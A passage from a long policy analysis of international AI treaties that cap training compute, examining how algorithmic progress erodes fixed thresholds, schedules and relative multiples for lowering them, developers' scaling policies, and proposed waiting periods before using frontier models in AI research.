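In a later paper, Scher informally estimates that research towards frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

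Cutting research effort by 90% may reduce progress by less than 90%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and those who remain might pursue the best ideas first. The exponent λ represents this effect in the kind of equation that Whitfill and colleagues use. The table applies Scher's estimate to total research effort, starting from a gain of 3.5 times a year.

| Remaining effort | Yearly gain if progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1) | Yearly gain with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
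|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.13 |

Even the worst of these is far below the historical rate, but it would still matter over a pause of decades, because a gain of 1.5 times a year compounds to more than 3,000-fold in 20 years. The estimate is least reliable for secret projects that use AI systems as researchers. Such a project needs chips and a capable model but few human experts, and Scher considers AI systems much harder to detect than people.

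Restrictions would have considerable drawbacks. They would delay useful advances along with dangerous ones, as Barnett points out, and badly written rules could stop harmless work. Officials would have to judge what a piece of research might lead to, which is difficult even for researchers. They would find better training data especially hard to define, although data may account for most of the measured progress. The checks range from whistleblower protection to monitoring software on researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could use them for surveillance and political repression.

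Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, but anyone who doesn't expect it has little reason to support a ban on large training runs either. The harder objection is that a government could impose all these burdens on its own researchers and still miss a rival's secret project.

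### Three rates for planning

The later calculations use a low, a middle and a high rate. Each rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

| Rate | Situation | What a run of 10^24 FLOP could match after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A cap with research limits that mostly work | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | A cap without effective research limits, and some slowdown | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
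| 10 | A cap without effective research limits, and AI speeding up research | 10^29 FLOP |

The low rate applies if research effort falls to a tenth of its earlier level and much of the earlier work was duplicated. It is also close to the 1.6-fold annual improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction for a budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP. A successful ban on research could lower the rate further, but planners shouldn't count on perfect compliance.

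*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier models needed about six times less compute each year for the same capability, which is a reasonable starting point for the middle rate. However, budgets were growing when those models were trained. Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly gain of 2.1 times with growing budgets and 1.6 times with the fixed one, so fixing the budget reduced the exponential growth rate by almost two fifths. The same reduction lowers six to about three. This adjustment is rough, but the draft treaty's designers also used three, which makes comparison easy.

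The high rate is Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training. If AI doubled the speed of research, two years of threefold gains would fit into one, raising the middle rate to about the high rate. MIRI's median for catch-up progress was higher still, at 16, so the high rate isn't a worst case. A treaty that caps training but not research should be designed for the high rate, because a threshold set too high could allow a dangerous model before anyone had time to lower it.

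## Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP will eventually permit the models its designers wanted to prevent. The obvious remedy is to keep lowering it. How urgent that is depends on how long the original cap would keep preventing those models.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Call the cap T, and let F be the size of a past training run that nobody should be able to match. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what used to take T × g^t. The cap fails when that product reaches F, so the number of years it lasts is

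t = ln(F/T) / ln(g).

Choosing F is a political decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says a treaty could aim to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, or to stop anyone from going beyond the best existing models, which might appeal to people worried about jobs. The institute cares mainly about superintelligence, but because nobody knows how much compute one would take, it recommends keeping new models below the present frontier anyway. That would make F the largest training run so far. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the draft treaty's cap.

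The cap then lasts 5.7 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, 2.7 years at tenfold, and 1.5 years at sixtyfold, the top of the published range. The table lists the years for other values of F.

| Run that nobody should match (FLOP) | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10^26 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 15.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
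| 10^27 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The row for 10^26 FLOP may be more realistic, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, and some of them advanced the frontier. If the goal is to keep AI from advancing past Grok 4, the 10^27 FLOP caps in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* have no holding time, because they already allow a training run twice as large as Grok 4's.

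Algorithms also improve between the run that F describes and the start of a treaty. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If training algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match it by about March 2028, which is 14 months after the start of a treaty that took effect in January 2027.

Starting with a lower cap helps only modestly, because the holding time depends only on the cap's logarithm. A cap ten times lower lasts 2.1 years longer if algorithms improve threefold a year, and one year longer if they improve tenfold. Slowing progress from tenfold to threefold a year more than doubles the holding time, whatever the cap. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This fits a case where progress is fast and a dangerous model needs only somewhat more compute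 than the cap allows, though it sounds too pessimistic next to the table. For example, if algorithms improve sixtyfold a year and a dangerous model initially needs ten times the capped compute, the cap holds for seven months.

### Proposals to lower the cap

To keep the effective limit constant, the cap has to fall as fast as training efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at T should be T/g^t after t years. With efficiency tripling each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three.

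Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something like this in his 2023 *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted to "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms improved. In that passage, he doesn't give a rate or say who would set one.

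A treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and require member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. The draft says that dangerous systems will take less compute over time. An international agency, which the states would still have to negotiate, would eventually adjust both thresholds. Until then, the members must hold the review but don't have to change anything.

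Even if a conference picked the right number every year, training algorithms would keep improving between meetings. By the day before each meeting, the effective cap would have risen threefold or tenfold, depending on how fast they improve. The members could avoid this by setting the cap for the methods they expect at the end of the year. Erben and colleagues apply the same logic to raising a threshold. They want the EU's threshold to keep pace with ever larger training runs, so a regulator that reviews it every six months should allow in advance for a doubling.

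Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene an expert panel regularly and let regulators act quickly on its advice. Unlike most proposals, theirs explains how the panel would choose the threshold. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the trigger for the ban itself but think they are good enough to calibrate the threshold. They leave the choice of tests to further research and want a substantial safety margin because the results are imprecise.

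A panel that works this way reacts only to models that already exist. A laboratory that matches an old result with a tenth of the compute has already had the chance to run the same method at the full cap.

The panel could also miss efficiency gains made in secret. Under the draft treaty, using any method outside the list of approved techniques in a monitored run would count as evidence of forbidden research. If inspectors enforce the list, the models they see will improve slowly, mostly through better choices within the old methods. Secret progress would not appear in those models, so the panel could wrongly conclude that efficiency gains had stopped.

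### A power to change the number, and the power to block it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most developed procedure. It would put a technical body under a Director-General, who could immediately change the compute thresholds, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. To last more than thirty days, a change would need the approval of an Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

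Thirty days is quick enough for steady progress, since even at tenfold a year, efficiency rises by only about a fifth in that time. But on day 31, a single veto restores the old threshold. Both governments would be voting on a limit that burdens their own companies, using evidence that each partly keeps secret. A government whose researchers had found a much better training method would gain the most from keeping the old threshold, and it could veto the change without explaining why. The council also appoints the Director-General and can dismiss them, so one who kept issuing unwelcome orders might soon lose the job.

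Scher and colleagues have a good reason for including the veto. They think no agreement would work without both countries, and neither is likely to let an international official bind it permanently. A small council can also change the rules faster than a conference of every member state.

Numerical limits were easier to set in the treaties cited as precedents. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A kiloton measures the explosion itself, so better bomb design did not loosen the limit. Two other treaties set limits below what the parties already had. The 1922 naval treaty required them to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required each side to retire more than four thousand warheads. These two treaties show that states will sometimes accept a cap below the current maximum, but they are weaker precedents for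 a compute threshold that must keep falling because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

EU law already lets the European Commission adjust a compute threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't need a full vote in Parliament. Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* grants this power for five years from August 2024 and extends it automatically unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects.

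Almost two years into that period, the threshold was still 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Legal power to act quickly evidently doesn't ensure quick action, even without two rival superpowers holding vetoes.

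In Europe, too, the pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and call lowering it a "last resort". They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a lower threshold would include many older ones that the regulator has no staff to assess. They also argue that society may adapt to a capability that was once dangerous. A pause could avoid the problem of older models, because the draft treaty lets people keep using them. It would still have a staffing problem, because inspectors would have to approve many more training runs if the treaty body lowered the monitoring threshold along with the ban threshold.

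### Making the cap fall by default

A treaty could write the reductions into its text, so that the cap falls by a fixed percentage each month unless the council agrees to stop it. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, but a veto would now block attempts to stop the reductions or loosen the cap. This is the best answer to the veto problem, though either country could still hold out for a slow schedule when the treaty is negotiated. A country could also withdraw, which Miotti and Wasil's draft allows on six months' notice.

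Automatic reductions are also harder to manipulate. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could time their work around predictable reviews and disclose selected results to influence the next threshold. If a published formula set the threshold, disclosures would not change it. A developer might still hurry to start a run before the next reduction, but would gain little, because a threshold that falls threefold a year drops only about 9% each month. For declared runs, the treaty could apply the cap in force on the day inspectors approve the code, since the method is largely settled by then. Large runs often take two to six months, and developers need to know at the start whether they may finish.

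But a formula cannot respond to a sudden breakthrough. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body to fixed review dates, partly because algorithmic breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. They accept that continuous assessment makes planning harder for developers. They also suggest combining approaches, for example by adding an emergency procedure to regular reviews.

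During a pause, the cap should fall by default, the Director-General should be able to speed up the fall for thirty days, and only consensus should be able to slow or reverse it. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a better method. The cap would therefore rarely need to rise again because of changes in algorithmic efficiency, unless the schedule had lowered it too quickly.

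### The cost of a wrong rate

Suppose the treaty lowers the cap by a factor of s each year while efficiency actually grows by a factor of g. After t years, the effective cap is the original cap multiplied by (g/s)^t. The table shows this multiplier after three years.

| Yearly reduction in the cap | Efficiency really grows 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 27 | 1,000 |
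| 1.5-fold | 1 | 8 | 296 |
| 3-fold | 1/8 | 1 | 37 |
| 10-fold | 1/296 | 1/37 | 1 |

If negotiators plan for algorithmic efficiency to grow threefold a year and the actual rate is tenfold, a legal training run after three years can match a run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If the actual rate is 1.5-fold, the effective cap tightens eightfold, to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's threshold after three years is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in both cases, so nobody could tell from the schedule which had happened.

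A schedule that lowers the threshold more slowly than algorithms improve still extends the holding time, to ln(F/T)/ln(g/s). If the threshold falls threefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold a year, a legal run would match Grok 4 after 5.2 years, compared with 2.7 years under a fixed cap. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, the same schedule extends the holding time only from 1.5 years to 2.1.

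Lowering the cap too fast is easier to correct than lowering it too slowly. If the cap falls too fast, people lose useful models they could have trained safely, but the treaty body can grant exceptions and the council can agree to raise the cap later. If it falls too slowly, somebody may train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterward would not remove it. Barnett points out that a government could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

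This favours a steep schedule, but a steep schedule would ban more training than necessary if the pessimists are wrong. If the threshold fell tenfold each year, the ban would reach 10^22 FLOP, the draft's present line for monitoring, after two years. After three, it would reach 10^21 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-2's training run in 2019. If efficiency had grown by only 1.5 times a year, the treaty would by then have outlawed almost all useful training of language models to prevent a danger still many years off, which governments would have trouble defending to their universities.

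It might be easier to agree on a steep schedule at first, with a planned vote on whether to continue it. The schedule would have to continue by default, or the veto problem would return. The treaty's other thresholds need schedules too. If only the ban threshold fell, it would reach the monitoring threshold after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, leaving no monitored band below the ban. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is harder to schedule, because nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training by itself is becoming more efficient.

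### When the cap reaches ordinary computers

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in the treaty's standard format, or about 6 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP reaches that level after 6.8 years if it falls threefold a year, or 3.2 years if it falls tenfold a year. To enforce the cap from then on, inspectors would have to know what every chip of this kind was doing each week.

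A week is also a generous standard, since someone breaking the rules could train for longer. One H100 running for a year performs 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and at the threefold rate the cap falls below that after 3.2 years. Chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats cheaper hardware and better algorithms as parts of the same problem, because both reduce the hardware needed to reach a given capability. If the price of an operation keeps falling 1.35-fold a year, then after only 5.3 years a chip that costs as much as an H100 does now could reach the falling cap in a week.

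These figures somewhat exaggerate what one chip can do. They assume that it never idles, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model it can train. Using several chips would solve much of that problem, and they would still fit in a cupboard.

A lower cap becomes hard to enforce well before it reaches a single chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, and that even its own limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It relies partly on the two years a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, during which inspectors might notice it. But if training efficiency triples every year, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 243 days after one year of progress, 81 days after two, and 9 days after four. Lowering the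 legal cap would make these shorter runs illegal, but inspectors would still have less time to find them.

A schedule therefore has an end date. Let M be the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect. The cap can usefully fall until it reaches M, and from then on it is a fixed cap again. The total time before somebody can match F without being caught is

t = ln(F/M) / ln(g).

The formula no longer contains the starting cap, so a treaty that set its cap at M on the first day would hold for just as long. The schedule's advantage is that people can keep training larger models legally in the early years, while those models are still safe. The table uses Grok 4 as F and assumes the schedule matches the true rate.

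| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP | Cap lowered to 10^22 FLOP, then held | Cap lowered to one H100-week, then held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 15 years | 27 years | 34 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 12.4 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 4.7 years | 5.9 years |

The last column requires policing individual chips, which is probably unrealistic. The middle column assumes reliable detection of 16 chips running for a week, which is also optimistic. Under that assumption, a pause can last several decades only at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, which already assumes that limits on research mostly work. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the schedule adds two years. That could matter a great deal if safety researchers were close to a solution, but Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades.

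Barnett describes this process as ending when a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point governing AI through compute probably stops working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that, before then, the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the start. Registering small clusters early is much easier than looking for them later, when each matters more and their owners have had years to move them.

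### When the training pipeline changes

All these calculations treat progress as a single factor that a lower threshold can offset. The researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argue that this no longer describes how developers build models. They accept that regulators could keep updating the threshold if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. But developers are also adding new training stages and new sources of training material, and it isn't known how much capability each adds per operation or how they interact. They conclude that simple updates to the threshold are "likely insufficient".

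Suppose a treaty body lowers its compute cap tenfold because reasoning training has made models perform as if they had used ten times the pretraining compute. A laboratory that trains a plain language model for translation loses nine tenths of the compute it was allowed, although it never used the new method. Another laboratory combines reasoning training with text from a much stronger existing model and gains more than tenfold, so the new cap is still too high for it, and no single cap would suit both laboratories. A rate of algorithmic progress estimated from pretraining loss would also have missed the change, since the gains came after pretraining.

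The draft treaty tries to keep training methods fixed through a list of approved techniques, which covers model design, data selection and generation, and reinforcement learning algorithms. If the list works, every approved run uses known methods, and an operation in 2030 adds about as much capability as one in 2027. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore expects compute to track capability better under a treaty that restricts research than it does today. The separate limit on post-training also helps, because operations spent on improving an existing model no longer count the same as operations spent on pretraining.

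This reply is convincing for declared runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors don't check the methods used in runs below that threshold, where new methods would first appear. If the treaty body wanted to permit useful inventions, it would also have to update the list, and each addition could again change how much capability each operation yields.

The other possible answer is to test capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues would calibrate the threshold to what finished models can do, so it wouldn't matter which stage of training had produced a gain. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performed like an older one trained with 10^25, the panel could lower the cap without knowing why. It would still have to choose between a cap strict enough for the best training method and one that leaves room for everyone else. A ban logically calls for the strict cap, so the translation laboratory would have to apply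 for an exception.

Erben and colleagues foresaw a version of the problem that neither answer fully solves. Developers might stop training new base models and keep improving old ones with methods that need very little compute. Capability would rise while total compute barely changed, and a threshold low enough to catch the improvements would catch nearly everything else too. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, but later evidence is mixed. Cursor's Composer 2.5 needed a great deal of further training, which a compute limit would catch, while Phi-4-reasoning needed almost none.

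The DeepMind and Epoch writers want to keep compute thresholds, partly because they expect the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers who use the most compute. That is a good argument for using a threshold to select the largest runs for scrutiny. But once a pause has been lowering its cap for several years, the largest runs are already illegal, and the danger comes from small runs that use better methods.

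## Thresholds set as a multiple of the largest existing model

A schedule requires negotiators to guess how fast training will become more efficient. They could avoid guessing by tying the limit to an existing model. A rule with a relative threshold bans or regulates any training run that uses more than k times the compute of the largest run so far, where the rule specifies k. If k is 1/10 and the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

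The rule can compare runs in raw compute or in effective compute, and the two versions behave very differently in a pause.

### Why ordinary regulators might want a moving threshold

Developers keep increasing the compute used in their largest training runs, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run would catch a median of only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The paper suggests that a regulator could update such a threshold every three months.

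The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because 165 is a running total and 14 to 16 is the number of new models in one year. To make them comparable, the table shows the increase in the median total from each year to the next.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | New that year above 10^25 FLOP | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
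| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

By 2028 the fixed threshold covers about three times as many new models as the relative one, so the relative threshold is more manageable for an agency whose staff doesn't grow.

The stability comes largely from how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. They assume that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run takes 20% of all training compute, the models in that range together use 4.5 times as much compute as the largest run. If they average a third of its compute, there are 13 or 14 of them. This number doesn't depend on total compute, so it stays the same as compute grows. The historical counts varied more, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. The forecast's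 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35.

Kumar and Manning add that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. A regulator who thinks society adapts to each generation of models can reasonably let the threshold rise. A pause is based instead on the belief that some capabilities are too dangerous no matter who has them or how many rivals have caught up.

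### A raw multiple in a pause

If the pause works, nobody trains a larger model, so a threshold set as a multiple of the largest model's raw training compute stays fixed. Better algorithms would weaken the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP threshold at the same rate if it were written as 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. If the aim is to stop anyone from matching the largest existing model, how long the threshold works depends only on k and on how fast training becomes more efficient.

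The record could also keep rising during the pause. A country outside the treaty might keep training, or the treaty body might grant an exception for one very large run. Each new record would raise the cap for everybody. If the largest run outside the coalition grew fivefold a year, its recent rate, and efficiency grew threefold, a legal run's effective compute would rise 15-fold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed cap. The cap could also rise without a new training run. Grok 4's figure is an outside estimate, and if xAI showed that the true number was twice as high, the cap would double.

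A threshold set at any multiple above 1 of the largest existing model's training compute would permit a new record. If the limit is twice the largest run, each run that reaches the limit doubles it, so ten such runs would raise the limit about a thousandfold. Such a threshold is therefore harmless in a pause only if another rule already prohibits the larger runs it would allow.

### The same multiple in effective compute

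Let E be the effective compute of the largest model when the pause begins. The rule allows a run only if its effective compute is no more than kE. For a method with a compute-equivalent gain of f, the most raw compute a run may use is

R = kE / f(kE).

Suppose the gain of the best available method, measured at kE, starts at f₀ and grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the raw limit for that method is

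R(t) = (kE / f₀) / g^t.

The part in brackets is the raw cap on the first day. If we call it T, the formula becomes T/g^t, the same falling cap as in the previous section. But g is now measured, so negotiators don't have to choose the rate in advance. If T is 10^24 FLOP and the verifier finds that the best method has become four times as efficient, the limit for that method falls to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, whether the improvement took seven months or three years.

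Setting the limit this way has two advantages over a schedule. The limit falls as soon as the verifier has measured a breakthrough, with no emergency vote. It also depends on the method each developer uses, so a laboratory that trains a translation model with an old method keeps its full allowance, while one with a better method gets less.

Measurement errors also do less damage than errors in a schedule, at least when they stay the same size. If the verifier always finds only half the true gain, the limit is always twice as high as it should be, whereas a schedule that falls too slowly gets further from the right number every year. But the verifier, like an expert panel that reviews the cap, can miss methods developed in secret. A measured limit also has the problems that come with defining effective compute.

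Using the largest model's own training recipe as the reference method would reduce one of those problems. That model's effective compute would then equal its raw compute by definition, and nobody would have to extrapolate from an obsolete design such as the LSTM. But the model's owner would have to give the inspectors the recipe.

### The multiples in developers' safety policies

AI companies already use relative thresholds, though mostly to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this definition if it showed a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

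The policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, so it used calendar time for those. If a model was just below a dangerous level, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further increases in effective compute to less than fourfold until safeguards were in place.

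The same document included a rule close to a pause. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with equal or greater capabilities, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". Staff would compare each new model with the restricted one during pretraining and stop training if the new model became as capable. This rule is a ban with k equal to 1, and it would have applied no matter how few operations the new model needed.

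OpenAI's early policy called for tests after effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Larsen quotes the passage and notes that OpenAI didn't define "effective compute". A reply to Larsen's post says that Google DeepMind's policy also referred to effective compute.

When a threshold is set as a multiple, the time between tests depends on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow. Anthropic now uses an example in which a year of ordinary progress triples both, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, a fourfold threshold would be reached after about seven and a half months and a twofold threshold after less than four. If a pause froze compute but algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, the fourfold threshold would be reached after 15 months.

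The ninefold example comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on how to recognise a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning an 81-fold gain in one year instead of two. That version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has no numerical trigger for testing. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that certain risks significantly exceed those of earlier models.

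The change makes sense for a company that wants to use all its evidence about a model, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty because the company decides what "significantly" means. The old fourfold trigger wouldn't suit a ban either. It only started a round of testing, after which the newly tested model became the baseline for the next round, and a ban's baseline can't move in this way.

### Amodei's waiting period

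Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation to slow AI's role in building its own successors. One element would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The passage, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doesn't specify how to measure the difference in capabilities.

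Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes it as covering "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Amodei has said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Taken literally, the quoted wording means any advance would trigger the delay, which is stricter than "significantly greater". But it doesn't specify whether the frontier is Anthropic's own best model or the industry's.

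A waiting period would probably slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the effect would be modest.

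Lifland also estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, a wait that restricts research delays dangerous capabilities more than a much longer wait that restricts only training.

There are at least three ways to decide which models have to wait:

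- **A multiple of effective compute.** Anthropic's old factor of 4 would be much too coarse. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute rises only about 1.7 times in 90 days, so a company could make several waiting periods' worth of progress before the rule applied.
- **A judgement with a penalty.** In a proposal by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a family of models is covered once any version is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. A developer who wrongly denies this pays a penalty. Once a family is covered, the developer files a fingerprint of each version's exact parameters with an auditor, and the days count from the filing.
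- **Age.** Researchers could be limited to models at least a certain number of months old. This is one of the options compared by elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*.

A model's age is by far the easiest criterion to check, since the auditor needs only a date and a fingerprint. But an age rule treats a trivial update the same as a breakthrough, which developers would resent, though a capability floor could exempt weak models. Judging models by capability is fairer but is likely to cause a dispute over every new model.

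A pause would need a more permanent rule than a waiting period. elifland and romeo describe a "freeze", in which developers may never use models above a chosen capability level for AI research. Unlike a limit on new runs, this would cover models that a company had already trained when a treaty began. It would slow the growth of g instead of lowering the cap, so the two rules would work well together.

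### When the largest model is secret

The public may not know which model is the largest. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on how it covers unreleased models. If secret models count, a company that reveals a larger one raises a cap on raw compute for everyone. If the cap is a tenth of the largest run and a developer discloses a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's total, the cap rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers who wanted looser limits would have a reason to exaggerate how much compute they had used, and to check their claims, inspectors would have to reconstruct a training run that had already finished.

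If the threshold is based only on public models, it is easier to check, but the owner of a stronger secret model can keep that model and use it for research. The safest arrangement is to name the reference model when the treaty is signed and let later disclosures lower the threshold but never raise it.

Secrecy causes a different problem for tests and waiting periods, because a company could compare its new model with a strong internal one and report only a small improvement. The proposal by annawang prevents this by counting a model as the baseline only after it has completed its own waiting period. Anthropic's current policy is weaker here because the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of an internal model starts when the company itself decides that the risks have grown significantly.

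### Many small steps

Suppose a rule covers any model with at least four times the effective compute of its predecessor. A developer who increases effective compute by a factor of 3.9 each time never triggers the rule, but after five steps the latest model has about 900 times the effective compute of the first. Smaller steps also avoid the threshold, and an increase of 10% a month compounds to more than threefold in a year.

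Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by measuring from the last model to receive a comprehensive assessment. A second 3.9-fold increase would have brought the total to 15 times that baseline, well past the trigger. A waiting period with a fixed baseline still leaves a smaller gap, because a developer can use any model below the trigger immediately. If "significantly greater" meant a doubling, researchers could always work with a model almost twice as strong as the last one to complete its wait. That would shorten the delays in the forecasts above, which were already only a few months.

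For a ban, the baseline should be the reference model named on the first day, and it should never reset, so that all the small steps count towards one total.

### Rivals with different largest models

A treaty could base each developer's cap on its own largest model, or set a common cap based on the largest model in the world. Training Grok 4 took about 52 times as many operations as training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If each company could use a tenth of the compute of its own largest model, xAI's cap would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek's, if V4 Pro is its largest model, would be just under 10^24. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that made its companies' disadvantage permanent. If the cap for everyone were a tenth of the world record, DeepSeek could train a model with five times the compute of V4 Pro. The United States might object to a common cap, which wouldn't stop the weaker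 side from advancing.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on which model a new one is compared with. If a company has to wait only when its new model beats the best in the industry, companies behind the leader never wait, and the leader loses up to 90 days of its advantage each time. If each company compares its new model with its own previous one, every company waits, including those far behind, which pose less danger.

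Anthropic's current policy shows how hard it is to base a commitment on rivals' progress. The company promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about competitors to tell whether the condition is met.

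A common ceiling below every party's best model avoids most of this, and the draft treaty already has one in raw compute. To express that ceiling in effective compute, both sides would need a reference model that neither could misrepresent. A model with public parameters, such as Kimi K2, would work better than a secret one, because American and Chinese inspectors could each run it and measure its performance. They would still have to estimate how much compute a listed recipe needs to match it, unless the treaty banned any new model that performed better.

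## Limits on training loss in place of compute

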